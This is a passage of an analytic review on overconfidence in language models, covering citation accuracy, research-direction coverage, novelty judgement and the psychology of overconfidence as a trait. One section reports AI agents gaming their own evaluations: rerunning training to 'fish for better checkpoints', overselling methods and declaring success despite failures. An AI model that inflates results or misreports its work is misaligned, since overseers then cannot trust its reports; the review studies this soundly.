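Some specialised tools do better still. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 references from a clinical tool that retrieves documents before it answers. They confirmed no fabrications, but did not check whether the references supported the tool's medical claims.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

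In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations to answer 130 research questions. They tested whether each cited link worked, and a language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

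The researchers also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. The table gives the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think the models confuse facts from different sources when they have too many to combine. But their scoring may exaggerate the decline. When a citation came at the end of a passage, they applied it to every earlier sentence in that passage without its own citation. If more searching led to longer passages, the cited page had to support more sentences, including some that the citation may not have applied to.

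In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 800 medical questions to seven models and found that the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the responses. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support.

These percentages don't separate small overstatements from claims with no basis in the source. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, examined the errors more closely in a task modelled on newsroom research. They collected 300 documents about efforts to ban TikTok in the United States, mostly news articles and legal documents. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to specific testimony in a court case. Each tool answered from sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents,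 except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One researcher checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, which provides citations with its answers. Some errors were false quotations, but most misrepresented real documents. For example, the tools described an article as "written for a general audience" without any basis. They also presented opinions as facts, such as a senator's view of the dangers of TikTok, given at a hearing. One ChatGPT answer presented a ban as a response to Chinese policy, an idea that is not in the document it cited.

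Hagar and colleagues call this "interpretive overconfidence". The term fits the senator example especially well because the tool removed the words marking the claim as one person's opinion, which made it sound more certain. A benchmark that checks only whether sources exist would miss this error. But 40 answers on one topic are too few to estimate error rates precisely, and no second annotator checked the judgements.

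### Confidence in individual references

Neither Topaz and colleagues nor Hagar and colleagues asked the models how confident they were in each reference, so their results concern overconfidence in the behavioural sense. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, did record a confidence figure for each citation, but the citations were to articles of law instead of scholarly papers. Three models had to say which article of the EU's or Saudi Arabia's data protection law covers a given matter. Some questions had no correct article, and the models could always answer that there was none or that they were unsure. Usage limits on the free services cut the number of responses from a planned 720 to 372.

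False citations had an average confidence of 0.91, and 91% of them were at 0.8 or higher. Correct answers averaged 0.95, so confidence did little to help users spot the false ones. When the models had to find an article that existed, they were right 94% to 100% of the time for the EU law but only 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. Alrajeh doesn't report average confidence for each law, but 82 of the 90 false citations concerned the Saudi law, so the models were probably well calibrated on the EU questions and highly overconfident on the Saudi ones. The task was the same for both laws, which suggests that overconfidence can vary as much within a task as between tasks.

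A cautious tone doesn't guarantee that an answer's sources support its claims. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public search and research tools with 303 questions. On the 168 questions about debates, it counted an answer as overconfident if the answer gave only one side and a language model gave its tone the top confidence rating. Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper mode gave no overconfident answers by this definition, but 90% of its relevant statements lacked support from its sources. For GPT-5's deep research mode, 15% of answers were overconfident and only 12.5% of relevant statements lacked support.

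Models may contain some information about which references are wrong even when their answers don't show it. In *GhostCite*, real citations were more likely than invented ones to reappear when a model answered the same request again. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect errors from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B, with a separate classifier for each part of a reference. They distinguished right from wrong entries with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92 on the part they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other parts. In this model, the signal for a wrong title is largely different from the signal for a wrong author list, which is evidence against a single internal signal for all errors. The separation was weaker in Mistral Small, where classifiers trained on one part worked noticeably better on other parts than they did in Qwen.

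## Proposing research directions

In the third task of *GIScholarBench*, a chatbot reads a description of a paper and suggests research that could follow from it. Li and colleagues call the chatbots overconfident here because they give their suggestions without hedging, yet the suggestions cover few of the topics that researchers later pursued. The scores are fair evidence that the suggestions are narrow, but the experiment did not test whether the chatbots overestimate how much their suggestions cover.

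### Task and scoring

The researchers gave the same three chatbots prompts based on 335 seed papers from their corpus. In each prompt, they included the paper's title, journal, year, citation count, keywords and abstract, and asked for 8 to 10 distinct research directions. Each direction had to be concrete and actionable, and the list had to vary in methods, scales, regions and problems.

Li and colleagues compared these suggestions with what researchers did next. For each seed, they collected the papers that cited it in later years and turned their titles and keywords into lists of word weights, much as in the citation task. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort these lists into 20 groups with similar vocabulary, which served as topics. A later paper or suggested direction counts as reaching a topic if its cosine similarity to the centre of the group is at least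 0.15. One text can reach several topics or none.

If Rᵢ is the set of topics that the later papers for seed i reach, and Sᵢ is the set that the chatbot's directions reach, then

Topic Coverage = |Sᵢ ∩ Rᵢ| / |Rᵢ|

Novel Miss Rate = |Rᵢ \ Sᵢ| / |Rᵢ|

Topic Coverage is the share of the real topics that the chatbot also reached, and Novel Miss Rate is the share it missed, so the two always add up to 1. The reported miss rates of 0.88 to 0.91 therefore add no evidence beyond the coverage scores of 0.12 to 0.09.

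To measure how concentrated a list is, the researchers used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market:

HHI = Σ (nᵢⱼ / nᵢ)², summed over the topics j = 1 to 20

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of directions for seed i in topic j, and nᵢ is the total for seed i. Ten directions in ten different topics give an HHI of 0.10. Eight in one topic and two in another give 0.68, a nine-to-one split gives 0.82, and ten in a single topic give 1.

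They also report a "kernel entropy" for each chatbot but give no formula. It is higher when the directions spread more widely over a map of the field.

| Measure | Later citing papers | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic Coverage | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Concentration (HHI) | 0.64 | 0.70 | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |
| Spread (kernel entropy) | 0.308 | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.179 |

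### The unexplained baseline

The real papers' coverage score of 0.22 is puzzling. By the printed formula they should score 1, because they cover all of their own topics. Li and colleagues do not explain how they got 0.22. It is also unclear what they compared, since they write that they joined the titles and keywords of a seed's later papers into one document, while the formula treats the papers separately.

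The researchers may have divided by all 20 topics. In that case, the later papers reached about 4.4 topics for an average seed. If the chatbots' scores still use the printed formula, the papers' score isn't comparable with theirs. If the later papers reached four topics and a chatbot reached two of those four, the papers would score 4/20, or 0.20, and the chatbot would score 2/4, or 0.50, although it reached half as many topics. If the researchers divided by 20 for the chatbots too, Claude reached about 2.4 topics per seed and the other two chatbots about 1.8 each.

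Alternatively, Li and colleagues may have scored some of the later papers against the rest. The 0.22 would then show how well one set of real papers predicts another, and Claude's 0.12 would be more than half that score. They write that Gemini and ChatGPT missed about 91% of the topics in later research, but a coverage of 0.22 would mean that the real papers missed 78% by the same measure.

### Whether the lists are narrow

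The concentration index doesn't have this problem because it describes each set of texts separately. Gemini's and ChatGPT's lists were more concentrated than a nine-to-one split between two topics, while the real papers were slightly less concentrated than an eight-to-two split. Claude's 0.70 is close to the real papers' 0.64. On the map of the field, all three chatbots' lists covered a smaller area than the real papers and overlapped heavily with one another. The lists are therefore probably narrower than the later research, but several features of the scoring make the size of the difference uncertain.

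The number of texts can skew the comparison. Fifty papers will usually reach more topics than ten directions, even if they are no more varied, while a single paper that falls in one topic has a concentration of 1 whatever its subject. Li and colleagues don't report how many later papers each seed had. For a fair comparison, they could draw 8 to 10 later papers at random for each seed.

The topics also take their vocabulary from the real papers' titles and keywords, so a chatbot that describes the same subject in other words may not reach the threshold. For example, a suggestion to study "how hot weather affects older residents" could fail to match a topic based on "urban heat island" and "vulnerability".

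The index measures a different kind of variety from the kind the chatbots were asked for. Ten studies of urban heat that used different methods in different cities would satisfy the prompt but could still have a concentration of 1. Papers also cite earlier work for many reasons, such as to credit a dataset, whereas the chatbots had to suggest research that followed naturally from the seed. A direction that no later paper pursued doesn't count toward coverage, however original it is, so low coverage alone doesn't show whether a list is conventional or unusual.

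### Whether a list implies completeness

Li and colleagues argue that a list without caveats makes an "implicit claim of completeness". This is hard to accept, because the chatbots were told how many directions to give and were never asked to cover the field or mention what they had left out. Someone who asks a colleague for ten ideas and gets ten doesn't conclude that no others exist. Unlike a false title, which is wrong however the reader takes it, a list of ten directions is misleading only if the reader assumes that it covers the field.

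Some readers, perhaps including doctoral students new to a field, will assume that a chatbot's list of research directions includes the main ones. Li and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to search for directions that a model may have overlooked. But the assumption is the reader's, and a narrow list could mislead them even if the chatbot, when asked, would accurately estimate how little the list covers.

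Lack of diversity is a simpler explanation for narrow lists than overconfidence. Language models tend to produce probable text, and the most probable suggestions for a paper are likely to be the obvious ones. A model can therefore list ten similar ideas without overestimating how much of the field they cover.

A chatbot that ended every list with "other directions are possible" would no longer be overconfident by this definition, but the caveat wouldn't make its list of ten ideas any broader. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar pattern in two runs of AI research agents. When the agents reviewed their own work, they identified many of the problems that expert reviewers later raised, but they responded by adding caveats to their findings and continued with unpromising directions.

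### When the task does ask for a complete list

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, studied completeness directly, using problems whose solutions a program can count. They say a model shows reasoning overconfidence when its confidence in a set of answers exceeds the set's recall, which is the share of all correct answers that the set contains.

Their benchmark has 1,000 timetabling problems and 700 number problems. In the timetabling problems, a model must list every way to schedule a set of courses without double-booking a teacher or room. In the number problems, it must list every subset of the given integers that adds up to a target. In one example, five subsets of ten integers add up to 62. A model that found two of the five and stated 95% confidence would have a recall of 40% and be overconfident by 55 percentage points.

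The researchers told the models to output all solutions and then asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They told three standard models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off) to think step by step. They compared these with three reasoning models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on), which write out long working and can revise it before they answer.

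ECE, calculated with recall in place of accuracy, was above 0.78 for every standard model. It was lower for the reasoning models, ranging from below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini to above 0.56 for the two open reasoning models. When the timetabling problems became more complex, the standard models' recall fell sharply but their confidence stayed high, while the reasoning models lowered their confidence.

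Guan and colleagues also asked the models to recheck their answers and add anything missing. The standard models found less than 0.3% of all solutions this way, and the reasoning models at most about 3%. Telling a standard model that there might be other solutions helped considerably more. Combining 32 separate answers from Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode raised its recall from 10% to 50% on timetables and from 21% to 51% on number problems. Any one answer therefore left out many solutions the model could find.

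The researchers explain these results with a "cognitive-rigidity hypothesis", which is that a model's reasoning settles too early on one path and stops exploring others. As evidence, they found that the middle layers of Qwen3-8B spread attention more widely over the preceding text with reasoning mode on. This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because it comes from one model and the two modes differ in many other ways, including how much text they produce.

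The wording of the confidence question also makes the result harder to interpret. In the preprint *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), models had to rate their "confidence in the proposed answer", according to the appendix. Since the task was to find every solution, a model could take this to mean confidence that its list was complete or confidence that the listed solutions were valid.

Qwen3-8B's results in reasoning mode show that whether a model looks overconfident can depend on whether its confidence is read as an estimate of completeness or of validity. On the number problems, 86% of the solutions it listed were correct, its recall was 21% and its ECE was 0.68. If its confidence was above its recall throughout, its average confidence must have been about 90%. That is 68 points too high as an estimate of completeness but only about 4 points too high as an estimate of validity.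 For timetables, the same calculation gives an average confidence of about 87%, compared with 55% valid solutions and 10% recall, so the model was overconfident on either interpretation.

The preprint also includes a test that is closer to proposing research. On NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended creative requests, Qwen3-8B scored 37% for the distinctness of its answers with reasoning off and 45% with it on. Its confidence was far from these scores, with an expected calibration error of 0.66 with reasoning off and 0.56 with it on. But a creative request has no complete set of answers, so it's unclear what a confidence of 90% should mean.

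The study makes it plausible that chatbots, if asked to estimate how much their proposed research directions cover, would overestimate it. However, o4-mini's low error shows that such overconfidence isn't inevitable, even on a task that requires a complete list.

### How models judge ideas

A model could also overrate the ideas it proposes, for example by presenting a familiar idea as new. In several experiments, models have judged the novelty of research ideas in general. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models rated ideas on a numbered scale using related papers. They mostly chose categories 3 and 4 and avoided the "not novel" rating. Their ratings were off by about one category on average.

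Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found a similar bias towards "medium novel", even though the models' reasoning closely resembled that of human experts. The bias overrates unoriginal ideas and underrates the most original ones, so it isn't simply overconfidence. The researchers improved the judgements by 22% by estimating novelty from a model's internal activity during its reasoning and using that estimate to guide the final answer. As with the classifiers that detected wrong references, a model's internal activity held useful information that its answer did not express.

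Models' judgements of novelty are also unstable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six models as judges and found that small changes to the prompt altered their accuracy, especially when some of the ideas came from a language model. Even a model that judged human ideas consistently could become unreliable when generated ideas were included. A single favourable rating is therefore poor evidence that a model consistently overrates generated ideas.

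Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The method had to be as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models hadn't seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and the model seems to have copied earlier techniques. Both models nevertheless described their methods in detail and barely acknowledged existing work.

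These reports were overconfident in the behavioural sense, but a false belief doesn't fully explain them. The models' reasoning showed that they had based their methods on existing work. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. If a model assesses its work accurately in its reasoning but omits that assessment from its report, better calibration wouldn't solve the problem.

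Other errors look more like real misjudgements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra treated this as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a flaw in its own set-up. Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to have AI agents produce a machine learning paper, and three of the attempts failed. The six recurring problems they list include "overexcitement that declares success despite obvious failures".

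Hong and colleagues found that models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in Epoch AI's next round of tests, none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. That result shows the quality of the models' work but not how highly they rated it.

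A model that oversells its work, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did, may not be overconfident about completeness. It could overrate its ten ideas and still fairly estimate how many others it has left out.

### What a direct test would ask

To test for overconfidence about completeness, researchers would have to ask a chatbot how much of the field its list covers. After it lists its ten directions, they could describe the 20 topics and ask what share of the topics in later research its list includes. Its signed overconfidence would be its estimate minus its actual Topic Coverage. If the list covered only 12%, a chatbot that estimated 10% would be well calibrated despite its narrow list, while one that estimated 70% would be overconfident by 58 points.

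The researchers could also ask each chatbot for the probability that later papers will take up each topic. If a chatbot gave a high probability to a topic missing from its list, it left the topic out for some reason other than expecting nobody to study it. With 335 seed papers and 20 topics, this would produce 6,700 probabilities per chatbot, enough to calculate ECE and AUC as for factual questions.

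Researchers should vary the request. One prompt could ask for ten directions and another for a list that covers all the main topics. If the second prompt produced much broader lists, the narrowness of the first lists would be partly due to the request. Human experts should respond to the same prompts, since they too may overestimate how much of their field ten ideas can cover.

Researchers would need to ask for these estimates explicitly. A common alternative is to ask a question repeatedly and treat agreement between the answers as confidence, but this fails when many answers are acceptable. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked models to name one correct answer to questions that had one, two, four or six correct answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on questions with one correct answer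 and questions with six.

| | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48% | 62% |
| Confidence from agreement | 51% | 36% |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 92% |

Accuracy rose, but agreement fell because the model alternated between different correct answers. On the questions with six correct answers, the model was underconfident by 26 points when agreement was used to measure its confidence, and overconfident by 31 points when its stated confidence was used. A paper can lead to far more than six worthwhile research directions, so disagreement between repeated lists would reveal little about the model's estimate of how complete any one list is.

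## How psychologists test for a general trait of overconfidence

Li and colleagues found shortcomings in all three scholarly tasks and concluded that one kind of overconfidence caused them. Psychologists face a similar problem when someone misjudges their own performance on several tests, because the errors could come from a lasting disposition or from the tests themselves. To find out which, they measure many people's overconfidence on several tasks and check whether those who are most overconfident on one are also the most overconfident on the others, which is reading 2 applied to people. The evidence is mixed, partly because of measurement problems that also arise with language models.

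### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

In *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy distinguished three things that researchers had called overconfidence:

- Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did. A student who believes she got five questions right, but got three, has overestimated her score by two.
- Overplacement means wrongly thinking you did better than other people. A student who guesses that her score is the best in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
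- Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is correct. A student who is 100% certain that she got exactly five questions right, but got eight, is overprecise even though she underestimated her score.

Moore and Healy found that overestimation of one's own score and overplacement relative to others often go in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but wrongly believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe that they did better than others. Overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate, is more persistent.

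The signed measure of overconfidence that researchers use for language models is closest to overestimation. A model that states 80% confidence on each of ten questions in effect predicts eight right answers, and the measure compares that prediction with the actual score. Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, planned to compare overprecision in people and models by asking for a full distribution of beliefs.

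### Correlations between three tasks

Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, gave 381 baseball fans three tests of ten questions each. The fans predicted the winners of upcoming games, solved visual puzzles with eight options each, and guessed people's weights from photographs to within ten pounds. After each test, they estimated their own score and the average score of all participants. They also used sliders to estimate the percentage of participants who got each score from 0 to 10.

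The researchers calculated the three forms as follows:

overestimation = estimated own score − actual own score

overplacement = (estimated own score − estimated average score) − (actual own score − actual average score)

overprecision = actual variance of all participants' scores − variance of the participant's slider distribution

Variance is a measure of spread, so a participant with a narrow distribution gets a high overprecision score.

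| Average out of 10 | Baseball | Puzzles | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 5.02 | 4.38 | 1.85 |
| Estimated score | 5.49 | 4.21 | 5.40 |
| Overestimation | +0.47 | −0.18 | +3.56 |

As a group, the fans greatly overestimated their scores on weights and slightly underestimated them on puzzles. This doesn't fit reading 1, which requires overconfidence on every task. Overconfidence could still be a trait in the sense of reading 2 if the same people's estimates were the highest relative to their actual scores on each task.

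Overestimation and overplacement were each only weakly correlated across tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.10 for overplacement and 0.12 for overestimation, so a person's overestimation on one task accounts for only about 1% of the variation in overestimation on another. Overestimation on baseball had a correlation of 0.22 with overestimation on puzzles and 0.15 with overestimation on weights, but the correlation between puzzles and weights was −0.01. For overprecision, however, the average correlation was 0.68, which looks like strong evidence for a trait.

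### Stable confidence and stable overconfidence

The 0.68 shows that people's confidence was stable, but it says little about whether their overconfidence was. Let V be the actual variance of the scores on a task and v the variance of one participant's slider distribution. The participant's overprecision is V − v. Since V is the same for everyone who takes the test, it has no effect on the correlation:

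corr(V₁ − v₁, V₂ − v₂) = corr(v₁, v₂)

The correlation of 0.68 doesn't depend on the actual scores. It means that people who drew narrow distributions for one task tended to draw them for the others. They may have been consistently confident, or they may have had a consistent way of using the sliders. As a group they weren't overprecise, because their distributions were too wide on average for all three tasks. For baseball, the average variance of their distributions was 5.58, while the actual variance was 2.40.

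Other studies also find that confidence is fairly stable across tasks. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* compared people's average confidence on four tests of memory, visual perception and executive function. The correlations between tests ranged from 0.21 to 0.39, except for one pair, which correlated more weakly. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes a broad confidence trait that many studies have found across general knowledge, reasoning and perception. This trait is related to cognitive ability but distinct from it.

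Stable confidence doesn't guarantee stable overconfidence. In the earlier example of three models that always stated 90% confidence, changes in accuracy alone reversed their ranking by overconfidence.

### Repeating the tests and changing the measure

A trait should also persist over time. Li, Hale and Moore repeated their study after ten months and got usable data from 138 of the original participants. All nine measures (three forms of overconfidence on three tasks) correlated positively with their earlier values, but only at 0.17 to 0.46. The same correlation for a questionnaire on open-minded thinking was 0.71. The puzzles and photographs were the same both times, which may have made people's results more consistent. Correlations between tasks were again low for overestimation (0.15) and overplacement (0.19) and high for overprecision (0.65).

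A shorter interval between tests made less difference than one might expect. When 135 American football fans predicted game winners twice, a week apart, their scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.29 for overestimation and 0.49 for overprecision. Li, Hale and Moore note that scores on standard personality questionnaires correlate at more than 0.9 over a week.

Psychologists have also tested whether different measures of certainty agree. In one experiment, 242 people tried to identify ten blurred images and estimated how many they had got right. They then expressed their certainty about that estimate in four ways: on a seven-point scale, by betting up to a dollar on it, by giving a range that they were 90% sure contained their true score, and by assigning a probability to each possible score.

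If all four answers reflected one underlying level of certainty, they should have correlated fairly well, but the average correlation was 0.11. When the researchers simulated people who derived all four answers from a single probability distribution, and added random noise, the average was 0.46. This comparison may be too demanding, because the simulated people ranged from almost certain to almost clueless, and real participants may differ less. But academics who predicted the results also expected higher correlations than the researchers found. In a similar experiment with basketball fans, the average correlation was 0.20.

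Participants used the same sliders in every task, which makes the 0.68 correlation for overprecision weaker evidence of a general trait. The correlation might have been much lower if they had bet money in one task and used sliders in another.

### The case for a trait

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Individual differences in overconfidence*. They accept that correlations between single measures tend to be modest, but argue that combining many measures reveals a stable "core overconfidence" common to all three forms. They found that this core persisted over short and long periods and remained when they minimised the correlations in accuracy between tasks. In a 2023 paper, they had found correlations of 0.22 to 0.59 between the three forms, using questions on geography, history, literature and science.

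Low correlations between tasks and a reliable common core are compatible. If any two tasks have a correlation of r, a standard formula gives the reliability of a person's average over k tasks:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between tasks is r = 0.12, a person's average score has a reliability of 0.29 over three tasks and 0.73 over twenty. An average over twenty tasks could identify generally overconfident people quite well, even though a result on one task would barely predict the result on another. The two sides disagree partly about whether to call such a weak influence on each task a trait.

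Another argument is that the usual measure of overconfidence hides the trait. It subtracts a person's actual score from their estimate of that score, so the result reflects skill and luck as well as confidence. Luck can account for much of the variation in scores. In Li, Hale and Moore's study, the baseball scores had a standard deviation of 1.55, close to the 1.58 expected for the number of heads in ten coin tosses. Subtracting such a score from a person's estimate adds mostly noise.

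In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) tested for overconfidence with a task on which people have little basis for confidence. Participants saw each of ten distorted images for a fraction of a second and chose between two descriptions, such as "chimpanzee" or "baseball player". They then estimated how far above chance they had scored. They averaged about 5.9 out of 10, slightly better than guessing, but those who gave high estimates did no better than the rest.

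The estimates had a correlation of 0.54 with estimates on a similar set of images 15 days later, and 0.53 in a second study. They also predicted belief in conspiracy theories, with a correlation of 0.34. But overconfidence on the image task correlated only weakly with overconfidence on tests of numeracy and analytic thinking. Correlations among the three tasks ranged from 0.14 to 0.32, which Binnendyk and Pennycook write is far below what they would expect if all three measured the same trait.

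A task that nobody can do well removes the noise from differences in skill, but it also makes overconfidence almost the same thing as confidence. If everyone's expected score is the same, the most confident person is also the most overconfident. The task can identify people who are confident without good reason, but they may not be the most overconfident on tasks where skill matters. Binnendyk and Pennycook also acknowledge that the task may specifically measure people's confidence in their perception.

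Researchers from both sides, including Moore and Pennycook, then ran a joint study, agreeing on the tests and recording their predictions in advance. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* gave 942 American adults several new tasks on which performance was meant to be random. People's confidence on one task was robustly related to their confidence on the others, and the researchers concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". Li, Hale and Moore point out that the study measured confidence the same way on every task, which may have raised the correlations.

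They concede that their own study has the opposite weakness. Participants gave only one estimate of their score per test, and single answers are less reliable than averages of many. When Binnendyk and Pennycook asked for a confidence rating after every image and averaged the ratings, the correlation over 15 days was 0.77, compared with 0.53 for a single estimate in the same study. In *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures*, Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet (2025) analysed data from 103 studies and about 6,000 people and found that estimates of a person's confidence become more reliable with more trials, up to about 50.

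Unreliable measures lower correlations, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. If overestimation had a reliability of 0.4 on each task, an observed correlation of 0.12 would rise to 0.30, which is still modest.

Evidence from twins is also consistent with a weak general tendency. Tymula (2025) estimated in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, using data from 1,120 twins, that genes account for about 19% of the variation in overestimation and 17% in overplacement. Most of the rest came from influences specific to each person, a category that in twin studies normally includes measurement error.

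People seem to differ in how confident they generally are. They probably also differ in how overconfident they generally are, but this difference is much weaker on any one task, and researchers need many measures to detect it.

### The inference from three scholarly tasks

*GIScholarBench* lacks most of what psychologists use to test for a trait. The table compares it with the study of baseball fans.

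| | Baseball fans | *GIScholarBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 381 people | 3 chatbots |
| Measure | The same three for every task | A different one for each task |
| Stated confidence | After every task | None |
| Correlation between tasks | Calculated for every pair | Not calculated |
| Repeat | After ten months | None |

The lack of stated confidence is the most serious gap. Without it, the researchers have only the chatbots' scores, and low scores on all three tasks could simply mean that the tasks are hard. The baseball fans answered every question and got 50% of the baseball predictions, 44% of the puzzles and 19% of the weights right. They slightly underestimated their scores on the puzzles, but someone who hadn't seen their estimates might conclude that they were overconfident on all three tasks.

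Li and colleagues may mean overconfident behaviour, which can be shown without a confidence figure but requires a record of how assertive each answer was. They published no count of hedged or declined answers. If the chatbots almost never hedged, as they say, then the chatbots' assertive manner stayed the same across tasks while the share of wrong or missing content varied. Like the 0.68 for overprecision, this would show that the expression of confidence was consistent, but not that its excess over accuracy was.

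Li, Hale and Moore found that people's certainty looked inconsistent when only the measure changed. *GIScholarBench* uses a different measure for each task, so a difference between tasks could come from the task or the measure. A 28% accuracy for titles also can't be compared directly with a topic coverage of 0.12, because they have no common scale.

Three chatbots are too few to give a meaningful correlation. They can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tasks would produce the same ranking one time in six. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 540 for one as weak as the 0.12 found in people. They would need more if many of the models came from the same few companies, because those models are likely to be similar.

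The chatbots' ranking also changed between tasks. ChatGPT was far more accurate than Claude when asked for titles, but Claude's research directions covered more topics than ChatGPT's. If low scores indicated overconfidence, Claude would be more overconfident on the first task and ChatGPT on the third.

The benchmark is therefore relevant only to reading 1, that models are overconfident in every task, and only in the behavioural sense. For the reasons given earlier, its support for that reading is strongest on titles and DOIs, weaker on citation lists and weakest on research directions.

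Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure calibration, that the chatbots keep changing, and that their findings may not extend beyond geographic information science. They also call for tests on more kinds of models to determine whether overconfidence is "a general property of current LLM architectures". These limits are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that overconfidence is "task-invariant". In the introduction they write that examining their three hypotheses "is expected to demonstrate" that overconfidence is not task-specific, but they do not say what result would have counted against this.

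### Data that would make it a test

The researchers could keep their three tasks and ask each chatbot to predict its own score. For titles, it would give the probability that its answer is right. For citations, it would estimate how many of the papers it lists cite the seed paper or are cited by it, and graders would check the list against complete citation records. For research directions, it would give the coverage estimate described in the previous section. The researchers could express all three predictions as percentages and subtract the actual score from each.

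Suppose a chatbot predicts that it will get 90% of titles right and gets 80% right, predicts that 15 of its 20 references are correct when 10 are, and predicts that it has covered half the topics when it has covered 12%. It is overconfident by 10, 25 and 38 percentage points on the three tasks. Researchers could also measure its behaviour by using the same rule on all three tasks to decide whether an answer is hedged, then reporting how often unhedged answers are wrong.

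Each task should include easy items, such as the titles of very famous papers, because reading 1 has to hold for those too. To test reading 2, the researchers would need several dozen models, including some of similar accuracy.

Noise would be a much smaller problem here than in studies of people. A baseball fan who predicts ten games may be unwilling to predict a thousand, but the benchmark already has 10,865 papers for the first task, 816 for the second and 335 for the third. The researchers could split each set in half and check whether a model's overconfidence is similar in both halves. They could also rerun the same version of each model some weeks later, and repeat the test with newer versions to see whether the companies' models keep the same ranking.

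These additions would test readings 1 and 2, but checking for a common cause or for transfer would still require experiments that change the models or their prompts.

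## Overconfidence and task difficulty in eleven models

In a study whose main analyses they registered in advance, Michael and colleagues found that eleven models from 2024 and 2025 were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

### Six question sets

Four of the sets contain ordinary test questions. BoolQ has true-or-false trivia, SciQ has science trivia, SAT-EN has questions about reading passages, and LSAT-AR has logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. In HaluEval, the models saw a question with a supplied answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. About half of these answers were false. LifeEval, which the researchers wrote, has questions about the age at which a person will die.

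The researchers kept only the questions to which all eleven models gave a usable reply, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. The table shows averages of the eleven models' individual results. Rounding affects one of the differences.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading) | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
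| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic) | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval (supplied answers) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

When every question counts equally, the models' individual results average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are below the 88% and 79% quoted earlier, but the gap is the same 9 points. That gap depends heavily on the choice of questions. BoolQ and HaluEval, where the models were overconfident, make up two thirds of the total. On the science and reading questions alone, the models would have been underconfident by about 6 points.

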